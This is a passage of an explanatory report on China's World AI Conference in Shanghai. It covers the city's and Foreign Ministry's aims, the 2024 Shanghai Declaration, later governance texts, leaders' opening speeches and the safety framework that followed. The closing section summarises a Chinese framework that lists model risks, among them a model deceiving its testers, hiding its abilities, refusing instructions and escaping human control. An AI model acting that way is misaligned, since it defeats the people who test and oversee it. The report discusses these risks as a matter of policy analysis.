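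The second is the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, launched at the opening ceremony in July 2025. *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) lists its tasks as capacity-building, policy coordination and early work on global frameworks and standards that many countries could accept. These are close to the Foreign Ministry's agenda. A year after the launch, Fudan hosted one of the governance forums (Wu, *World AI Conference*, CGTN, 2026). The centre's website also reprints state media coverage of WAIC and WAICO, so part of its role is to publicise Chinese AI diplomacy. The centre gives Shanghai its own governance institution, but it is unlikely to criticise official proposals.

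### The party secretary

In a Chinese city, the Communist Party secretary ranks above the mayor. Shanghai's party secretary also sits on the Politburo, the party's leadership body of about two dozen people, and so outranks most of the ministers whose departments co-host WAIC. This helps explain how the city can host the conference with central ministries without becoming their junior partner. At the first WAIC, Jack Ma began his speech by greeting Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary, by name and everyone else as "leaders" and colleagues, according to notes from Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*.

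The secretary also recruits in person. The day before the 2019 conference, Li Qiang told a meeting of AI experts that Shanghai should "open the door wider" and gain first-mover advantages, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Experts gave advice on accelerating the construction of artificial intelligence highlands* (2019). On 18 July 2026 his successor, Chen Jining, met Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for work on how machines learn by trial and error. Chen urged him to bring his research closer to Shanghai's strengths in talent and innovation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2026).

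Local leaders have career reasons for this. Graylin writes, in a collection with colleagues, that their superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. He adds that companies often consider access to city and provincial leaders the most valuable help a local government can give. A conference where the party secretary meets founders and scientists provides that access.

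### Where the city and the Foreign Ministry agree, and where they don't

The Foreign Ministry has other priorities. At the press conference where Chen Jie presented the industry figures, the ministry's AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, talked about helping the Global South build AI capacity and reaching consensus on governance, according to the ministry. Its account of his remarks does not mention investment in Shanghai.

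The ministry's and the city's aims fit together best when Shanghai hosts an international institution. At WAIC in 2024, the UN Industrial Development Organization launched an AI centre of excellence for manufacturing (UNIDO, 2024). Shanghai also has a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation and is now the seat of WAICO. Each gives the ministry a channel to other governments and the city another headquarters.

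National leaders have also made governance part of the city's job. When Xi visited Shanghai in April 2025, he asked the city to lead in AI governance as well as development. Three months later, the *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2025) included carrying out the Shanghai Declaration among the city's tasks. In 2026, a meeting chaired by the mayor described WAIC as having a national mission in foreign cooperation on AI, according to a report carried by Webull.

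The commercial side has kept growing since the diplomats arrived. The 2024 conference had four sections: forums, exhibition, contests and demonstrations. In 2025 the organisers added a section for start-ups, where more than 200 young companies could meet over 100 investment institutions, and in 2026 they added one for attracting talent. Both additions serve the city's aims far more directly than the ministry's.

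Shanghai and the ministry also want resources to move in different directions. Shanghai's plans aim to draw companies, money and skilled people into the city, while the ministry promises to help other countries build their own AI. A training course for foreign officials can serve both aims a little if the officials go home and buy Chinese products. But a talented engineer who moves from a developing country to Shanghai helps the city and leaves the home country with less of the capacity the ministry says it wants to build.

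State investment may cause more friction. Graylin reports that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can count against them there. If so, some of the public money that keeps a company in Shanghai could make it harder for China to spread its AI overseas. Other central bodies want shares too, so this is not simply a dispute between the city and the Foreign Ministry. There is no public evidence that the city and the ministry have fought over the conference, though Chinese officials rarely air such disputes. For now they can mostly avoid competing, because the High-Level Meeting takes up only a small part of the four-day event and leaves the city plenty of room for business.

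## What does the Shanghai Declaration say, and whom does it bind?

Party secretary Chen Jining announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance on 4 July 2024. It is not legally binding, and there is no public record of a foreign government signing or adopting it. The declaration is a Chinese policy statement written in the style of an international agreement. The conference issued longer texts in 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 text covers several subjects that the declaration does not, including the duties of companies that build frontier AI.

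### The five parts of the declaration

The official English version of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) is about a thousand words long, with a preamble, five numbered parts and a closing appeal for support. Every paragraph begins with "we", but the declaration never identifies who "we" are. The verbs that follow include "agree", "resolve" and "decide", which diplomats normally use in negotiated texts.

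The first and longest part of the declaration is about promoting development. It favours research in fields such as healthcare, education and agriculture, wider use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and mining, and more training for AI professionals. It proposes "cooperation platforms" for transferring technology and promises to "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure". That promise could mean a great deal, because advanced chips and data centres are expensive and a few countries own most of them, but the declaration doesn't define a fair share or explain who would pay for it. It also promises to "avoid technical barriers", which could refer to American export controls or just to incompatible standards.

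The clauses on data are even harder to interpret. The declaration says data should flow freely, but also in an "orderly" way and "in accordance with the law", so a country with strict legal limits on data exports could claim to comply. It also opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", which might mean training models on biased data or keeping other countries' developers away from useful datasets.

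The second part, on safety, begins with data security and privacy. It then calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for AI to help prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". It encourages countries to write their own laws, set up ethics reviews and test AI systems according to risk. It does not specify how many risk levels there should be, who would do the testing, or what should happen to a system that fails. Each country is to act "in light of their national conditions", so two countries with incompatible tests could both be following the declaration.

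The Shanghai Declaration uses its strongest verb in a passage on propaganda, which says "We decide to jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation. The text requires any such action to respect international and domestic law, but it doesn't define disinformation. A government that treats criticism of its leaders as disinformation could therefore cite this passage in its defence. The same part promises joint work against hackers, terrorists and organised crime.

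The declaration omits some of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers. The preamble mentions "controllability", but the declaration does not discuss what to do if people lose control of an AI system. It also does not mention frontier models, or the possibility that AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

The third part, on the governance system, supports a "mechanism of a global scope" with the United Nations as the main channel and a larger voice for developing countries. Such a mechanism could be a treaty, a new organisation or a yearly meeting. The most practical proposal is for countries to share their policies and practices on testing, certifying and regulating AI, which they could start doing without agreeing on anything else. The third part also promises to strengthen accountability but does not specify who would be accountable to whom.

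The last two parts are short and largely uncontroversial. The fourth proposes public consultations and social surveys to give the public a part in decisions about AI, along with campaigns to teach people about the technology and its dangers. It does not commit governments to act on the survey results. The fifth calls for using AI to improve quality of life through healthcare, education and care for the elderly, and to help with environmental protection and energy management. Neither part sets a target, and the declaration as a whole has no deadlines, no budget and no body to check on progress.

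### Did any government sign it?

The published Shanghai Declaration has no list of signatories. It ends by looking forward to "positive responses from governments", scientists, companies and others, which suggests that its drafters were still seeking support. This is evidence against Thome's statement that "signatories agreed" to the aims of the five parts, although the text's repeated use of "we agree" makes that an easy inference.

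Official and press accounts differ on who issued the declaration. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the conference did. A city newsletter, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (Issue 52, No.2, July 2024)* (2024), credits Shanghai, as does China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). The headline of a trade press article, TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024), suggests the same. Only China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) says the event "adopted" the declaration. That word normally implies that participants could agree or object, but the ministry's account of the ceremony mentions no vote or signing.

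The guest list makes a signing even less likely. The ministry counted about 1,000 people at the opening and named three foreign guests: the president of Brazil's Supreme Court, Luís Roberto Barroso; the head of the BRICS countries' New Development Bank, Dilma Rousseff; and the head of the UN Industrial Development Organization, Gerd Müller. None of them had the authority to commit a national government to a declaration on AI. More than 30 countries took part in a ministerial roundtable at the conference, but Concordia AI's review of 2024 describes the roundtable separately from the declaration, which it attributes to the conference.

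The strongest evidence that foreign governments did not sign the declaration is that China publicises foreign support when it has it. On the afternoon of the announcement, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dai Bing, told a briefing at the conference about a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which the UN General Assembly had adopted unanimously three days earlier with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors. When governments did sign an agreement in Shanghai in 2026, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gave the number of countries and named the minister who signed for China. If even a handful of governments had signed the declaration, Beijing would almost certainly have published their names. Some may have seen a draft or encouraged it privately, but neither would count as adopting it.

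Neither the declaration nor the official accounts of it name a drafter. Chen's role suggests that the city wrote it, but Shanghai could hardly have released a text on world governance at a ceremony with the premier without Beijing's approval. The content also follows national policy closely. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, explains in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024) that the declaration was meant to extend and implement the principles of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The law firm Akin also links the two in *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024).

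The Shanghai Declaration does not bind foreign governments. For China, it is a political commitment that other countries can quote if Beijing later resists a role for the UN or refuses to share its testing practices. Shanghai's promise to carry it out means little because a city can't implement most of a text about relations between countries.

The declaration also seems to matter less to Beijing than the 2023 initiative. *Contribution by China* (2025), a paper on AI that the Chinese government submitted to a UN panel on science and technology in November 2025, opens with the text of the initiative. The initiative is therefore the better starting point for understanding China's basic position on AI governance, and the declaration can be read as a later elaboration.

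### How it compares with Bletchley and the 2023 initiative

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is not legally binding either, but it lists its signatories. Twenty-eight governments signed it, including China's, according to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*.

The two declarations differ most on risk. The Bletchley text focuses on frontier AI and warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or by not acting as people intend. It is particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Shanghai text covers hacking but not the rest. China had accepted the Bletchley wording only eight months earlier, so the omission does not prove that Beijing dismissed these dangers. The Shanghai text may have been meant for developing countries, many of which worry more about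 access to AI, but that is a guess based on its contents.

The 2023 initiative falls somewhere in between. The official English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The initiative also has a clause on military AI, which in the Chinese text on Secrss asks all countries, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI cautiously and responsibly. The Shanghai Declaration does not mention military AI.

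The initiative is the most forceful on sovereignty. It says that anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty, follow its laws and accept its jurisdiction. It also opposes using a technological advantage to manipulate public opinion abroad or to interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. The Shanghai text keeps the duty to obey local law and adds respect for "religious and cultural traditions and values", but it drops the word "sovereignty" and the warning about interference. A duty to obey local law would require an American company in China to follow Chinese content controls and a Chinese company in Europe to follow European privacy law. The Bletchley Declaration only acknowledges that countries may take different approaches because their circumstances and laws differ.

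Both Chinese texts treat access to technology as a matter of rights. The initiative gives every country an equal right to AI and condemns exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", a standard Chinese term for sanctions and similar restrictions. The Shanghai Declaration calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules", but its only line on restrictions is the mild one about technical barriers. The Bletchley text supports helping poorer countries build AI capacity but does not give them a right to the technology. A right to AI, unlike an offer of help, would give a government that wants to buy advanced chips grounds to object to export controls. But no other government signed the Shanghai Declaration, so a country that relied on it could cite only a Chinese statement.

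### The 2025 action plan

The next year, on 26 July 2025, the conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Several of its 13 points are more specific than anything in the declaration (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025). The plan proposes international standards for AI's energy and water efficiency, regular safety assessments of AI in public services, safety guidelines for open-source communities, and platforms through which countries could recognise one another's safety tests. It also supports two UN bodies then in preparation, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Concordia AI pointed out that the plan named no agency to carry it out. There is also no sign that other governments endorsed it, although a Kenyan broadcaster's report, Biegon's *Toward a Shared Future* (2025), called its release an "adoption" with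 extensive international participation.

According to China's Foreign Ministry, its AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, said a year later that China had advanced the plan's implementation. A July 2026 report by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance likewise describes a shift from general principles to institutions and projects. The centre also promotes Chinese AI diplomacy, so its assessment should carry limited weight. WAICO is the best evidence of follow-through, but the plan does not mention the organisation.

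### What the 2026 chair's statement adds

Much of the 15-point chair's statement of 2026 repeats earlier texts. The 2023 initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control, and the list of terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups has appeared in nearly the same words since 2023. The table compares the three conference texts on the subjects where they differ most.

| Subject | Declaration, 2024 | Action plan, 2025 | Chair's statement, 2026 |
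|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | No specific duties | Companies encouraged to exchange views and practices | Leading companies to develop models prudently, add guardrails and deploy them safely |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Clear limits on what agents may decide and do, with tracing and risk alerts |
| Critical infrastructure | Not mentioned, though cybersecurity is | Not mentioned | Possible threats to finance, electricity, telecoms and transport |
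| Trade | Avoid technical barriers | Reduce and remove technology barriers | Consider international trade rules for AI and keep supply chains stable |
| Disinformation | Joint action against it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Public consultation | Consultations and surveys | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most important addition is a set of duties for frontier developers. In the text published by Jiemian, point 8 calls on "global leading AI enterprises" to "advance R&D with prudence", equip their models with "necessary guardrails" and guard against "systemic risks". The 2024 declaration had only general language about regulation and industry self-discipline. But the new point doesn't define a leading enterprise or a necessary guardrail, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking compliance, so a company could claim to comply without changing anything.

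China had already accepted this idea at Bletchley, where the declaration gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but now the idea appears in a text that China itself issued. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference that while Chinese models lagged, officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate their uses. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, she argues, Beijing has more reason to address the concerns of foreign governments and researchers. Her explanation fits the timing well, although a duty on the world's leading companies would also fall heavily on China's American competitors.

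Point 8 also contains the warning about critical infrastructure. It links advances in frontier AI to "the security of and in the use of ICTs" (information and communications technologies), a phrase from UN negotiations on cybersecurity. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that he had noticed more discussion of these risks in China, and that many experts at the conference's forums feared threats were developing faster than society's defences. The 2024 text promised to prevent hacking in general, while the 2026 text specifically mentions critical infrastructure, where failures would do the most damage. Point 10 adds a call for worldwide arrangements for crisis management and emergency response.

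The point on AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks for a user, follows domestic policy. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies, the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC and the industry ministry, issued guidelines on regulating and developing agents (World Internet Conference, 2026). Two months later, the chair's statement called for agents to have "clearly defined decision-making authority". An agent that books a flight, for instance, should not also be able to move its user's savings. The statement also called for records of what agents do and better "endogenous" security, protection that developers build into the agent from the start. These requirements are more practical than most of the 2024 text, because a regulator could turn them into tests.

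The statement says countries "should consider formulating" international economic and trade rules for AI, so a country could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it. It doesn't suggest where countries might negotiate these rules. The same point calls for fair competition for companies from all countries and for stable supply chains. Both are obvious objections to American export controls, which the text does not mention. Binding trade rules could also limit China's own restrictions on AI exports, which may be one reason for the cautious wording.

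A smaller change concerns open-source AI. The 2025 plan urged countries to build cross-border open-source communities and share technical resources. The 2026 text still supports open source, but "in a responsible manner" and with respect for "the independent choices of enterprises". That wording would allow Chinese companies to keep their best models closed. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, says they might do so because frontier models are expensive to train, so companies need more revenue, and because more powerful models are riskier to release. She took Xi's speech as a sign that China was not ready to give up open source. The 2026 wording is consistent with that, but also with a gradual retreat.

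### How much weight the 2026 statement carries

The label "chair's statement" makes the status of the 2026 text clearer than "declaration" did in 2024, but the wording may still mislead. Phrases such as "the Conference recognized" and "the Conference stressed" suggest that participants discussed the text and reached a view. However, MLex recorded the statement on the first day of the four-day event, and the text already described the event in the past tense.

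China can produce a joint text when it has partners for one. A week later, on 24 July 2026, it hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which came out of the forum, opens with the member economies reaffirming "our commitment" to cooperation on AI. APEC's members are known, so it is clear who made the commitment. The APEC text is cautious, and the 15 points from Shanghai are bolder in places, perhaps because China did not need other governments to agree to each one.

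Chinese commentators have claimed more for the statement. In an interpretation that Xinhua published in August, Yao Xu, the secretary-general of the Fudan centre, concluded that the 15 points together build a new framework for global AI governance, according to the centre's summary, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). The sections on agents and critical infrastructure are new for the conference, but his conclusion is too generous because a framework for global governance would need other governments to accept it, and the statement has no procedure for asking them.

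### The other documents of 2026

Chinese government bodies also backed three more specialised documents, all released on 17 July. The NDRC's Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development is the most likely to lead to action, because the agencies that issued it can direct money and staff towards its aims. Its eight initiatives cover computing power, open-source development, joint training of skilled workers and cooperation on safety, according to LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). The plan also extends "AI Plus", China's national campaign to spread AI through the economy, to cooperation with other countries. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) presents it as a way to narrow the digital divide. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, concluded from a line on providing scientific public goods to the Global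 South that Beijing was openly looking for friends outside the West.

China's industry ministry helped guide an action plan on AI ethics. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the plan calls on countries to apply ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life and to match their precautions to the level of risk. Like the 2025 plan, it appeals to governments over which China has no authority, and it lets them act according to their own national conditions.

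The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and other organisations proposed an international initiative on AI agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) gives its name as the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. The initiative aims to let agents from different companies and countries identify one another and work together safely. To make this possible, it proposes common technical standards, compatible infrastructure and cooperation on moving data across borders, according to MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026).

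This is a real technical problem, and Chinese companies would benefit if foreign agents had to work with theirs. But Costigan points out that the initiative also has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", and the two aims could easily conflict. A Chinese shopping agent that deals with a European seller's agent would have to exchange personal data under two sets of privacy rules. Common technical standards would let the agents communicate, but the two governments would still have to agree on what data the agents may share and who is liable when something goes wrong.

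## What have China's leaders said at the opening, and what did it signal?

Since 2018, China's leaders have given the conference much the same message, that countries should develop AI together, share its benefits and keep its risks in check. Their description of the risks has changed the most. In 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control", and two months later a Chinese standards committee included phrases from his speech in its guidance on AI safety. That guidance isn't binding, and the concern about loss of control predates the speech.

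### The four texts

Xi's letter of 17 September 2018 reads mostly as a greeting. He wrote that AI was giving economies new momentum and changing how people live and work. He said AI also raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance that countries needed to discuss together. According to China Daily's bilingual summary, he said China was ready to cooperate on technology, data and markets for AI applications. He Wei adds that Xi expected AI to improve public services and the running of cities, which suited a local audience.

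Neither account of the letter mentions poorer countries' access to AI, human control or foreign restrictions. Xi was certainly thinking about the restrictions, but he evidently didn't want to raise them in a greeting to foreign guests. Kristy Loke recalls in the collection by Graylin and colleagues that, after American sanctions hit the Chinese telecoms company ZTE that year, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies such as semiconductors.

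Li Qiang's speech of 4 July 2024 contained much more policy. According to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he repeated most of the worries listed in the letter and made three suggestions. The first was to cooperate on innovation, including joint research, data flows across borders, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains. The second was to close the digital divide by helping developing countries build capacity and by offering cheap AI services to small businesses and the public. The third was to coordinate rules and standards through an international mechanism open to all countries, so that AI would be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The summary doesn't explicitly mention export controls, but Chinese companies couldn't buy the best American chips, which gave Li an obvious reason to ask for free trade in equipment and a "non-discriminatory environment".

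On 26 July 2025 Li again made three suggestions, this time putting wider access to AI first, according to *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025) by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. His main announcement was a proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. He also said that AI must remain a tool under human control, offered Chinese experience and products to the Global South, and promised to share more open-source technology, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025).

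The government did not publish Li's full remarks, and the Xinhua summary leaves out the sharpest ones. According to Deccan Herald's *China's Premier Li proposes global Artificial Intelligence cooperation organisation* (2025), he said that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" played by a handful of states and firms, and complained about a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on talent exchanges. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* quotes him on "technological monopolies, controls and blockage". TechCentral, a South African site, reports that he called the chip shortage a major bottleneck. Li named no country, but Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, pointed out that the speech came days after Donald Trump had announced plans to cut regulation.

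Anyone who read only Xinhua would therefore think that the premier had not complained about American policy. It is unclear why the agency omitted the passage, but it may have been because admitting that China lacked chips helps Americans who argue that export controls work. The omission also makes it harder to compare speeches from different years. Concordia AI found Li's main messages very similar to those of 2024 and saw little new on safety, but that judgement applies to the official summary.

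Xi's keynote of 17 July 2026 is easier to study because it has an official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina that until then he had given his richest speeches on AI at Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of them.

Xi began with "the questions of our era", as a bilingual edition of his *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) translates the phrase. He asked how people should get along with machines that think, how they can stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps widening.

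Xi answered with four observations. In the first, he favoured open source and the use of AI throughout industry. In the second, he asked countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI "always under human control". He ended that observation by calling on them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The third was about protecting cultural diversity, and the fourth covered the UN's role, common rules, and help for the Global South to prevent "new historical injustice". Near the end, after three pledges to developing countries, he said governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

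| Subject | Xi's letter, 2018 | Li, 2024 | Li, 2025 | Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open technology | Exchanges of technology and data | Joint research, data flows across borders | More sharing of open-source technology and products | Open source, collaboration and sharing |
| AI divide | Shared results, in general terms | Capacity-building and cheap AI services | Chinese experience and products for the Global South | Capacity-building, with three pledges |
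| Risk | New issues in law, security, employment and ethics | Nearly the same list | Need to balance development and security | Inherent and secondary risks, early warning, emergency response |
| Human control | No mention | AI should be controllable | AI must remain a tool under human control | Always under human control, with measures against loss of control |
| American restrictions, never by name | No mention | Free trade in equipment, stable supply chains | Monopolies, controls and a shortage of chips (press reports only) | Overstretching of national security |

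### What stayed the same and what was new

Some of the wording recurs from year to year. In 2024 Li called for countries to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards and to form a framework with broad consensus. He asked for a consensus framework again in 2025, and in 2026 Xi used almost the same words as Li had in 2024. Beijing has hardly changed its position that all countries should write the rules together. All four texts also put development before safety.

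Xi's complaint that the United States overstretches security is also a longstanding Chinese grievance, according to *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026). However, it had not appeared in published accounts of earlier opening speeches, and it went further than Li had. Li objected to the effects of US restrictions, such as scarce chips and trade barriers, while Xi objected to the security argument Washington uses to justify the restrictions.

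Xi also included that objection in his observation on risk, so a foreign government that welcomed his whole safety programme would be accepting an argument against export controls. By then Beijing was already considering limits on exports of advanced Chinese models, which made its own position harder to defend.

The 2018 letter described AI as a source of problems for lawyers, employers and officials. Li raised a broader concern in 2025 when he demanded that AI remain a tool. Xi then added that control could fail, and named the kinds of system a government would need to detect and respond to a failure. He did not define loss of control or give an example, and the term appears once in the official English text.

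The observation on cultures was also absent from the earlier texts. In DigiChina, Johanna Costigan tests it against the case of Taiwan, which is building its own language model from government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to rely less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, despite what Xi says about respecting other cultures.

### How specialists read these speeches

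Chinese leaders' speeches rely heavily on stock phrases, so specialists compare each speech with earlier ones, looking for new terms and changes in where they appear. Xiaomeng Lu notes that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI or in a brief list with other governance topics. The conference speeches support her observation. Li raised safe and controllable AI in the last of his three suggestions in 2024, while Xi devoted the second of his four observations to risk.

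Lower officials use a leader's text to judge what to study and what they can safely propose, so it also matters whether they repeat its new wording. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a lecture whose speaker cites the 2018 letter, despite its blandness, and urges the officials in the audience to study Xi's statements on AI deeply. The Politburo's study sessions have a similar use. They help to build consensus and send signals to lower officials, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina cites. In 2026 officials began repeating Xi's keynote within a day, when an assistant foreign minister summarised it for the High-Level Meeting, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

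Repeating Xi's phrases is weak evidence of action, though, because officials have good reason to quote him whether or not they intend to change anything. A new test, budget or legal duty would be stronger evidence.

### The argument over the 2026 speech

Arcesati is the most cautious about what Xi meant. She believes this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January, he had applied the idea to future technologies in general at a Politburo study session. But she doesn't think the speech shows that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before, leaned towards a wider notion of control that includes preserving human judgement and power, not just preventing systems from resisting being switched off. She thinks the best hint of a technical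 worry is the phrase "inherent and secondary risks", because "inherent" could refer to flaws in the design of models.

Lu is more willing to see a change of posture. She notes that Xi had also spent longer than usual on AI safety a few days earlier, at a national science and technology conference. She thinks Beijing takes the issue more seriously now that Chinese models are near the frontier, and she also sees a commercial motive. Over 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for AI "red lines" in 2025, and Lu thinks China gains from showing such people that it shares their concerns, particularly in countries where it wants its models adopted. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

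Kendra Schaefer is more concerned with what regulators will do next than with what Xi believes. She expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. She adds that the popularity of China's open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

Loke, who studies China's AI governance at MATS, a research programme for AI safety, thinks the speech was mainly about openness, which is central to all four of her observations. She sees the speech as the culmination of a policy that began with the American sanctions of 2018. Since 2023, she argues, regulators have preferred narrow prohibitions that leave developers room to experiment, so a blanket ban on open models is unlikely. She and Schaefer both expect testing before release, but differ mostly over how much it will restrict companies.

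Loke's account explains the first and fourth observations well, but it poorly explains the second, that Xi asked for laws, monitoring of the technology and emergency systems. It is also hard to disprove, because she says the future of open-weight models is "almost beside the point" if companies could share know-how and infrastructure instead. By that definition, Beijing could restrict its best models and still count as open.

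Other commentators disagree more sharply about what Xi meant by safety. Paul Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and reports a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists the speech first in its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Its quotation omits the words between AI's "staggering speed" and "loss of control", which makes Xi sound more alarmed than he does in the full text. In Shanghai, however, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support.

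### What came of the promises

Xi promised nothing specific enough to check in his 2018 letter. He led a Politburo study session on AI that autumn, but national AI policy was already more than a year old, and there is no reason to think the letter prompted the session.

Li's speeches are easier to test. In 2025 he turned the "international mechanism" of his 2024 speech into a proposal for an organisation. Concordia AI thought the plan vague at the time. Its *AI Safety in China #23* reported that Xi and a vice foreign minister repeated the proposal abroad that autumn, still with few details. Yet 29 countries signed the treaty creating WAICO less than a year after Li's speech. This is the clearest case of an opening speech that announced something that then happened, although 29 members is far short of the universal participation Li had wanted in 2024.

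Li's requests to other governments were less successful. Two years after he asked for free trade in equipment, Graylin found that export controls and American blacklists had become the main grievance of the people he met in Shanghai. The promise to share open-source technology has fared better because companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu released their models. They had commercial reasons for doing this, so Li deserves little of the credit.

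The three pledges Xi made in 2026 all run for five years. The 5,000 training places come to about 1,000 a year, or fewer than ten a year for each developing country if China spreads them evenly. The second pledge is to set up AI application centres with six regional groups: the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. Shanghai already had a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation, so the BRICS part of the pledge may require little more than extending it.

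The third pledge is to enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. This too builds on earlier work, since WIPO lists a "Mazu" early-warning initiative among the results of the 2025 conference. The pledge is therefore less novel but more believable, because the technology exists and a recipient country can confirm that it works. It is not established how many places China had filled by late 2026, or how many of the 30 countries had the system. China has more than four years left, so a slow start would be only weak evidence that it will miss its targets.

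### The safety rules that followed

The main safety text since the speech is version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released it on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the Chinese government issued it, which makes it sound more authoritative than a committee's guidance.

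Xi's keynote clearly influenced the wording of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface opens by repeating a sentence from the speech, and the drafters say they are looking for the right answers to his four questions. One of the framework's principles closely follows his call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and another names WAICO as a platform for cooperation.

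Xi's influence on the substance is harder to find. The committee had published version 1.0 in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025, so a third was probably due anyway. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) shows that version 2.0 already had a principle on preventing loss of control. Xi used the term in Shanghai ten months later, so he may well have been following the experts on this point.

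Version 3.0 helps with the dispute over "inherent and secondary risks" because the committee explains both terms. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. They include a model failing to absorb its safety rules in training, deceiving its testers, hiding its abilities or refusing instructions. Secondary risks are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include AI escaping human control. The misuse of AI belongs to a separate category, the risks of application.

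If Xi meant the terms in this sense, Arcesati's hint was a good one. At least the experts who advise the regulator do worry about alignment. Loke's reading fits the committee's usage less well. She took the two terms to mean risks internal and external to AI systems, and compared them to Western concerns about misalignment and misuse, but the committee doesn't count misuse as a secondary risk.

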